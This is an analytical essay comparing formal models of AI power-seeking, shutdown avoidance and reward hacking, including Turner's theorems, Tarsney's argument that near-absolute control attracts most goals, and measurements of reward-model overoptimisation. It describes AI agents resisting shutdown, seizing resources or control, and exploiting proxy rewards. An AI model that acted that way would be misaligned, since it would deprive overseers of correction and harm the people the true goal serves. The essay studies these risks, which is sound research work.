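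The best action isn't always the one that leads to more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a state from which it can reach any of three endings, or to another from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But going there is a detour for an agent that wants either of the endings it could reach from the second state, so it is the best choice for only a third of random reward functions. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separately that avoiding shutdown tends to give an agent more power and that it tends to be optimal.

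### What "most" means

The theorem about "most reward functions" rests on a count. Suppose the robot's rewards are 10 for being off, 5 for the library, 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the workshop, so it prefers to switch off. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four endings. The robot prefers to switch off in the six where being off gets the 10, and it prefers one of the rooms in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same count.

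Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, identical except for how the states are labelled. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. This count treats every rearrangement equally, but Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

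Turning the count into a probability requires an assumption about where the rewards come from. The simplest is that each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the four endings is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

Now suppose that the reward for being off can be anything from 0 to 2, while the rooms' rewards still range from 0 to 1. Half the time, the off state's reward is above 1 and exceeds every room's. Otherwise, the four endings are equally likely to be best, so one of the three rooms is best three times in four. The probability that staying on is best is therefore 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8. Adding rooms raises this probability only slightly, and even with a thousand rooms it stays just below 1/2.

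The theorem is still true here. The wider range could go to any of the four endings, and if it goes to a room, staying on is best with a probability of 7/8. Three of the four arrangements therefore favour staying on, and the average over all four is still 3/4. But designers who want a robot that accepts shutdown will aim for the fourth arrangement, which gives shutdown the wider range, and if they succeed, it doesn't matter that the other three are more numerous.

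Asymmetry can also make the problem worse. If the off state's reward ranges only from 0 to 1/2, perhaps because training rewarded the robot for finishing jobs, staying on is best about 97 per cent of the time.

The probability also depends on whether the rooms' rewards are independent. If the robot sees no difference between the rooms, they always have the same reward, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as with one room.

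### Resources, imperfect agents and training

An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doesn't use these rearrangements. The paper aims to make precise the idea that agents with many different goals would acquire resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the model's universe as a set of separate regions. The agent allocates resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gets.

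*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the model's main predictions. An agent will cooperate with others only while cooperating gains it more than taking their resources would, and it will leave human-occupied regions alone only if it values the state of those regions in itself. Similarly, a gardener who cares only about her roses has a reason to dig up the vegetable bed for its soil, even if she doesn't dislike vegetables.

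The prediction depends on what the agent values and on the rules that determine how useful the resources are and how much it must give up to take them. It does not depend on how many possible goals favour taking resources. This model is about controlling resources, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open.

Turner and colleagues assume that agents choose perfectly, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that assumption. It covers any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the chances of different outcomes. The procedure could be an entire training process.

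They call a procedure n-retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if each setting that leads it to favour A has n rearrangements that lead it to favour B, and no rearrangement counts twice. The settings that lead it to favour B must then outnumber those that lead it to favour A by at least n to 1. The perfect robot is 3-retargetable from the off state to the rooms. The 2021 conference version of Turner and colleagues' theorem is a special case in which the procedure is perfect choice and n is 1.

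Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: a ghost kills the player, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. A perfect player and one who picks an ending at random are both retargetable from death to fruit, but a player who always goes to the ghost is not.

The random player has no goals but still survives two times in three. If we treat the pursuit of goals as the core of the theory and remove it, the statistical result remains. So the result comes from the number of endings on each side and from treating them alike. The pursuit of goals is needed only for the stronger claim that an agent would give something up to keep its options open, which the random player would not do.

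Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning methods are more retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't send it anywhere else. A method that explores enough to find a sword in another room will fetch the sword if it's worth more than the key, so swapping the two rewards changes where the method goes. Turner and Tadepalli expect that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce systems that seek power over the world, though they say their results don't prove it.

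The strength of the effect depends on which settings are included. If each setting gives a separate reward to every possible screen of the game, n is huge, because far more screens are outside the first room than inside it. If each setting gives rewards only to items, the argument about the key and the sword shows only that at least half of the settings lead outside. The choice matters even more for a language model. Rearranging the rewards for all possible texts would mostly reward gibberish, and no company would train a model that way, so a result about most rearrangements is largely about systems that nobody would build.

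Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address part of this problem by considering which goals an agent could have learned from its training. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals may meet this condition, and they assume that each is equally likely. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't reach any state it visited in training.

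The proof uses Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem. Training gave no rewards for the new states, so a goal still fits the training if we swap the rewards it assigns to them. Suppose a goal leads the agent to choose shutdown, and we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could visit repeatedly. As long as no reward is negative and the agent gives enough weight to the future, it will now prefer to avoid shutdown. If there are n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

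Krakovna and Kramar's agents also collect the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents keep collecting it forever. Agents usually avoid shutdown in both models, so that result doesn't depend on this smaller assumption.

But the symmetry assumption remains for states that the agent hasn't seen. Krakovna and Kramar would like later work to relax several assumptions, including the random choice of goal and the complete break from training. Both matter because trained systems usually carry something over from familiar situations to similar new ones. If the office robot learned in one building to switch off on request, it will probably treat the switch in the next building similarly. The proof excludes this by making every swap of the unseen rewards equally likely. What the robot learned could make shutdown more attractive, as in the 3/8 case, or less attractive if training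 had mostly rewarded it for continuing to run.

### Goals drawn at random

Two philosophers have studied the question with decision theory instead of reward functions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, who rationally pursues randomly selected basic desires. He finds that she will be somewhat biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later.

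Gallow does not list survival among the biases he identifies. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* links survival to keeping options open, but *The Veto Variable* reports that Gallow thinks we should give no better than even odds that Sia's choices will promote her survival. The biases he does identify can also conflict. In his replies to readers, Gallow explains that more plans include an early choice that opens up later ones, which favors it, but that such a choice also leaves more to chance, which counts against it. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

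Two ways of treating goals as random lead to different conclusions about survival. Part of the difference may come from how modellers divide up the outcomes. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as one ending, but the world carries on after a machine is switched off, and an agent might care how. If the robot could choose among three ways of leaving the office before it switched off, there would be three endings with shutdown and three without, and staying on would be best only half the time. Gallow accepts that critics could object to how he assigns probabilities to Sia's desires, but he asks them which assignment they would use instead.

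Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about how utilities are assigned to outcomes. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in an outcome. It maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are random, but no outcome is more likely than another to be valued highly, every pattern of values is possible, and the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

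He then distinguishes three versions of the claim that agents tend to pursue something. Under the weak version, a random agent choosing between two options is at least as likely to choose the one with more of that thing as the other. Under the strict version, it is more likely to choose the one with more, and under the absolute version, it is practically certain to.

Whether power passes these tests depends on how we compare two positions. In the simplest comparison, one position offers all the options the other does and more. No agent can do worse with the larger set of options, and some will do better, so a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as a large sum of money might, practically every agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it.

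This argument doesn't need symmetry. Suppose there is a second off switch in the corridor, and the robot values using it exactly as much as the first. The robot then loses almost nothing by entering the corridor, even if the reward for being off ranges up to 2, because it can still switch itself off later. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to survival. A surviving agent usually has the option of doing nothing, which he treats, with some idealisation, as equivalent to being dead.

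The argument fails when shutting down is not equivalent to refusing now and doing nothing later. An agent might, for example, care about obeying a shutdown order when it comes. Tarsney allows that an agent could dislike seeking power as such. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so random agents could still favour power on balance. But developers do know something about their systems, because they try to train particular dislikes into them.

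Most choices close off something, so one position seldom offers everything that another does. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. This comparison requires symmetry, and its results are weaker. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power. It is strictly more likely to do so, though still not certain, if the larger set, after relabelling, surrounds the smaller one on all sides.

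He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it is certain to avoid the disaster there and has only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which position has more power, in any sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on the agent's goals.

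The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves every goal at least as well as any other position does, so the agent has nothing to trade off. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The claim therefore predicts more about an AI system that has a good chance of taking control of almost everything than about one with many rivals of similar strength.

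The agent must still compare this prize with the risk of failing. Suppose it values complete success at 1, failure at 0 and its current prospects at 0.9. It should try to take control only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If its current prospects are worth 0.2, a 21 per cent chance is enough.

| Model | What it changes | What it shares with Turner and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
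| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Regions and resources; no count of reward functions | An agent that pursues its goal rationally | The agent leaves human-occupied regions alone only if it values them for their own sake |
| Turner and Tadepalli | The agent need not choose perfectly | Every rearrangement counts equally | Most settings favour the larger set of outcomes |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Goals must fit the agent's training | Rewards for unseen states are interchangeable | At least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown |
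| Gallow | Random desires, with no reward functions | Rational choice and goals drawn at random | Several biases, but no better than even odds for survival |
| Tarsney | Any utilities over final outcomes | Symmetry, except where one position includes the other | Power is attractive, especially near-absolute power, but not all positions can be ranked |

### From open options to catastrophe

The case for an AI catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is more than a preference for open options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, because agents have more than one goal. For example, money would help him get many things he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent that does pursue power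 may also want only a little of it.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that an AI system would try to take over. The theorem might help answer people who say we could simply switch off a system that was trying to, because such a system would probably resist. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. In their sense, an agent also gains power when it puts itself in a better position to save whales.

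In his second objection, he imagines that developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the robot's office, with 100 sheep-counting states and three rooms, staying out of Dreamland would be best only about 3 per cent of the time. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI systems safe by adding sheep-counting states.

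Defenders can answer that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. A defender could count only outcomes that the agent has reason to value differently. That seems right, but it requires some knowledge of the agent's values, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge.

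Thorstad also argues that counting rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street and hates the idea of robbing her. If we list more crimes that he could commit against her, more rearrangements of his values will favour crime, but he doesn't become more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't assign his values to outcomes at random. Similarly, he expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

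This is probably Thorstad's strongest objection to the 2021 theorem, which doesn't include training. Krakovna and Kramar do include training, so they can say which other goals the agent might have learned. But they treat all of those goals as equally likely, and Thorstad would have the same reason to reject that. More counting can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about how training shapes values. Thorstad's optimism also needs evidence from trained systems. He cites a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research, but one chat response is weak evidence of how a much more capable model would act.

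### Three kinds of power

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, trace much of the confusion to the word "power". They distinguish control over resources that matter to people, the ability to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change, and usefulness for many possible goals. A traveller with money for a taxi has more power of the second kind than one who depends on the bus, because she can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down.

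They think a capable AI system would predictably seek the second kind, but the danger to humanity comes mainly from the first, and the second doesn't always lead to the first. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for 10 million dollars, but might not spend years of her life getting rich. An AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π needs computers. It might seize every chip factory, or it might decide that a healthy economy is a more reliable source of chips.

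Turner and colleagues' formula uses the third kind, usefulness for many possible goals. Levinstein and Rushing point out that this usefulness depends on what an observer believes about the agent's goals. A powerful AI system has no reason to seek a position just because it would have been useful for goals the system doesn't have.

They conclude that we should be agnostic about whether a system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence unless we know its goal and how it could best achieve it. Their personal estimate of the probability, which they don't calculate, is 25 per cent. That would be alarming even if it were several times too high. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related difficulty that the usual arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and argues that the leading accounts don't support the dangerous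 version of the claim.

Tarsney gives the best reply to these critics. He agrees that the formal results don't establish the case for catastrophe, but notes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. His argument about near-absolute power also partly answers the objection that agents may want only a little. A small gain in power may not be worth much trouble, but almost complete control would be the best available position for nearly any goal. Such control would not always be catastrophic, because an agent with good values might use its power well or refuse to take it by force.

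*The Veto Variable* offers a different reply, which doesn't require a distribution over goals. If an agent is sure of its goal and needs time to achieve it, people's power to stop it lowers its chance of success. Other things equal, the agent would be better off if they were less likely to use that power. The argument covers only agents that see no benefit in being corrected, and it excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the power. It also shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it can't establish that an agent would gain more than it lost by resisting.

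### One argument or several?

*The Veto Variable* cites three theorems together, and they are one argument at increasing levels of generality. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem includes the earlier one as a special case, much as Räz's proof covers the three predator models. Krakovna and Kramar then apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to trained agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes its chapter on learned policies as a translation of the theory of optimal policies. Thorstad notes that most of the later theorems build on the 2021 model.

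The later papers still add something, because each eliminated a rival explanation, which on Schupbach's account is what a new model should do. Before 2022, a critic could reasonably have suspected that the result depended on perfect choice. Turner and Tadepalli ruled that out, and Krakovna and Kramar showed that training doesn't automatically remove the effect. But none of the three papers ruled out the possibility that the symmetry between outcomes produces the result, because all of them use that symmetry.

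Symmetry is a much less secure assumption here than multiplication was in Levins's models of niches, because populations really do multiply, whereas developers train AI systems to favour some outcomes over others. Symmetry is probably false of any system trained for a purpose, though it may fairly describe an observer who knows nothing about the system's goals. The 3/8 and 97 per cent cases show that the error from assuming symmetry could go in either direction.

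The models of goal-directed agents share a simpler premise, that an agent choosing by the value of outcomes can't do worse with more options if the extra ones are free and it keeps the old ones. Tarsney's comparison of positions where one position's options include the other's relies only on this premise, so it provides some support that doesn't depend on symmetry. He acknowledges that his formal definitions have close parallels in the 2021 paper, but this part of his argument would still hold if every permutation argument failed.

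Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide the most independent support, since they use neither permutations nor random goals. But their conclusion is about taking resources, and an agent could keep its options open without taking anyone's. Describing all these models as predicting "power-seeking" makes them seem to agree more than they do. Gallow's model is the closest to an independent check on the survival result, and it doesn't confirm that result.

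There are therefore about two lines of argument for the claim that an agent would resist shutdown, one from symmetry and one from options the agent can keep without losing anything. The second applies to a real system only if it can stay on without giving up anything it values, including people's trust or doing as they asked.

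## Which results about reward hacking survive a change of assumptions?

The theorems about power-seeking compare many possible goals. Models of reward hacking start with one true goal and one proxy for it, and ask what happens as a system gets better at raising the proxy. They support three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Divergence:** some change would raise the proxy and lower true value.
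- **Decline:** if a system keeps raising the proxy, true value eventually falls.
- **Catastrophe:** if the system goes far enough, the outcome is much worse than if it had done nothing.

Suppose a city judges its hospitals by their waiting times. Divergence means a hospital could shorten its waits in some way that harms patients. Decline means a hospital that keeps shortening its waits will eventually start to harm patients, even if the early cuts helped. Catastrophe means patients end up far worse off than before the city measured anything. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, so proving divergence does not prove catastrophe.

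### When can two goals never come apart?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines divergence. A proxy and a true reward function are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it. This proxy sometimes rates a better plan and a worse one as equal, but it never rates the worse one higher.

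That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9 points, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. If the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe from reversals only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is indifferent between all policies. The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward function is therefore a direction in a space of frequencies, and if two directions differ, some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. Considering only policies that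 are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't rule out reversals, because the frequencies can still change in every direction.

The result changes if the robot has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a list always allows a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

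The claim of divergence is therefore very general but weak, because a tiny reversal counts as much as a terrible one and training may never find either. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

### Two goods and a fixed budget

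*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the decline in true value as a result of limited resources. In a small version of the model, a system splits ten units between two goods, a and b. True value is √a + √b, but the proxy counts only a. As the system moves units from b to a, starting at a = 1, true value rises from 4 to 4.47 at a = 5, then falls to 4 at a = 9 and 3.16 at a = 10.

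Changing any of several assumptions removes this fall:

- The total is fixed. If a could grow without taking anything from b, true value would keep rising.
- Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. If true value were simply 2a + b, every move from b to a would help.
- The system can use up all of b. If a rule kept b at 4 or more, the system would stop at a = 6 with a true value of 4.45, well above where it started.

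Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for any number of goods and any proxy that omits at least one. They assume that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. True value then ends up below any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall low enough.

That last condition determines whether the result is a decline or a catastrophe. In the example with square roots, true value never drops below 3.16, even when all of b is lost. If true value is instead ln a + ln b, no amount of a can make up for having no b, just as no amount of food can replace water. True value still peaks at a = 5, rising from 2.20 to 3.22, but then it falls without limit as b approaches zero. The two cases have the same proxy and budget, and differ only in how badly people need the good that the proxy leaves out.

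Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave every omitted good as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. This is hard to arrange, because designers may not know what they have left out. The second is for people to change the proxy as the system works. In the example, someone could tell the system to stop once *a* reached 5.

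### Following an arrow along a fence

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain decline without assuming diminishing returns. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use the same space of frequencies as Skalse and colleagues. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent through this solid in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

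A walker wants to go north but follows an arrow that points north-east. In an open field, every step takes her further north. Then she reaches a fence that runs east and slightly south. She can still move further in the arrow's direction by following the fence, but each step now takes her slightly south.

Whether optimising a proxy lowers true value depends on how far the proxy's direction is from that of the true reward, and on the angle of the boundary that limits what the agent can achieve. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. True value rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Decline was common, but most experiments showed none, even when the agent optimised the proxy as hard as it could.

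They also prove that an agent can avoid reducing the true reward if it knows θ, the largest possible angle between the true reward and the proxy. It should stop when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the most it could gain if nothing restricted its movement. If the walker knows that her arrow is at most 45 degrees off, she should stop when walking a metre moves her less than 0.71 metres in the arrow's direction. Along a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east, which is 65 degrees from her arrow, a metre gains only 0.42 metres, so she stops there.

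The rule makes the walker stop too soon if she really did want to go east. In the experiments, it prevented every decline but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the proxy is further from the true reward than the agent assumes.

### Measuring decline in language models

The best-known measurements of decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that is trained on people's comparisons of answers and then scores new answers. Studying this with real people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its outputs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the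 gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model from its original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

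d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The gold score returns to its starting level at twice its peak distance in the first formula, and at about 2.7 times its peak distance in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

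Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the decline in gold score. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train no separate reward model, although a quadratic curve fitted about as well. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward model.

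Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and gave their proxies between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the possible gain is proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't help, and even 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

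Aouad and colleagues fitted the peaks but not the size of any decline after them. They also prove that no decline occurs when the proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the data. The average true value then always equals the average proxy score, so raising the score can't lower the true value. A decline can occur only if the proxy overrates the answers that optimisation selects.

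The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues also share the assumption that a large reward model can stand in for people. They show how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's. If both models make the same mistake about what people want, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

### How rare are the proxy's worst errors?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether these results are fragile. It defines the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the proxy's error, and examines whether a penalty on KL divergence protects V. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if its large values become rare at least as fast as in some exponential distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. For example,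 human height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed.

Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one answer in every t has an error of at least t in its favour. This raises its average score by about 1 or more, however large t is. If the original policy gave such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is

(1/t) ln(1/(tq)) + (1 − 1/t) ln[(1 − 1/t)/(1 − q)].

The table shows this cost for three kinds of error.

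| Size of error, t | Power law, q = 1/t³ | Exponential, q = e^(−t) | Standard bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, and the penalty for exploiting them shrinks toward zero as they get larger and rarer. A model can therefore get an enormous average score while almost always behaving as it did originally, and its true value hardly changes. The other two kinds are light-tailed, and the penalty for exploiting their extremes never becomes small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

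So the same penalty can succeed or fail depending on the tail of the error distribution, which most discussions of reward hacking never mention. Failure here means only that the model ends up no better than the original policy. Despite the paper's title, that isn't a catastrophe in the sense used in this comparison.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result without a penalty. They select the options with the highest proxy scores and make the selection increasingly strict. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy's errors are exponential, the true value of the selected options rises and then levels off. If the errors instead follow a power law, it rises and then falls back to that of a random choice. But if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to true value among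 the highest-scoring options. For power-law errors, they estimate that a proxy with a 0.9 correlation with the true goal is safe only for choosing roughly the top half of the options. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

None of these cases with independent errors ends below its starting point, because a better answer needs less luck to reach any given score. Any method that favours higher scores will therefore choose answers that are, on average, at least as good as a random choice from the ones it started with. Optimisation may still bring no improvement.

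### When errors depend on true value

Real proxies may make larger errors about some kinds of answer than others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is exact for all better or worse answers. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value.

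Answers that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34. Few answers are good enough to deserve a score of 3, so most that get one are mediocre answers whose scores were inflated by chance. As the threshold rises further, average true value recovers but never gets far above 1, the top of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre answers need less luck to reach a high score. Average true value can therefore fall as selection gets stricter, even without heavy tails.

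Dependence between a proxy's errors and true value probably explains a puzzle in the measurements. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. The best input they found would have added only about 0.03 to the average score if the language model had used it 1 per cent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 13. With independent errors, such reward models shouldn't produce a decline in true value, but Gao and colleagues had observed one and had worked out that well-behaved independent noise could not explain it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on true value, so that the answers it overrates most tend to be bad ones. They admit that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and that other reward models may have heavier tails.

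### From decline to catastrophe

Dependence also makes much worse outcomes possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, yet the true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. This happens because the errors have heavier tails for worse options, so the highest scores come mostly from terrible options with very large positive errors.

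This case is meant to show what is possible, not what is likely, but another simulation is closer to real life. In it, a recommendation algorithm serves users who become hooked on what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this effect. The proxy still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

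In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that catastrophe is the normal result when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed proxy. They start by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. One moves at random, so it falls over and does little harm. The other is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world into something terrible. They define a catastrophe, which need not mean human extinction, as any outcome worse than a safety threshold set somewhere between those two results.

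They then ask how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to keep the agent above that threshold. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for luck. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried is averaged over possible environments, and p is this average for the easiest outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the designer must identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible.

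If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is only about 0.3 megabytes, but it is more than the 300,000 yes-or-no comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset could supply. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, but that depends on quantities nobody has measured.

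The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues let similar outcomes share a value, but they argue that this wouldn't help much if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The second theorem still doesn't let the agent learn about one group of outcomes from another, though people usually rely on that kind of learning when they teach general rules.

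Limiting the agent's capability changes the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. They also suggest letting the agent keep learning about people's preferences while it works. Their catastrophe theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the proxy is fixed in advance.

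### Which claims are robust?

| Model | What it supports | What can remove the result |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Divergence | A finite list of policies |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Decline, and catastrophe if an omitted good can fall far enough | Protecting the omitted goods or updating the proxy |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Decline in some environments | A more accurate proxy or early stopping |
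| Gao and colleagues | Decline, by measurement | Early stopping; more data weakens it |
| Kwa and colleagues | No lasting gain when errors are heavy-tailed | Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Decline with power-law errors, and catastrophe in a special case | Lighter tails; for catastrophe, independent errors |
| Marklund and colleagues | Catastrophe for a very capable agent | Limited capability |

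Divergence is robust. Skalse and colleagues' proof covers every reward function in every finite environment, as long as the agent has a wide enough choice of policies, and divergence also follows from the quite different assumptions of the other models.

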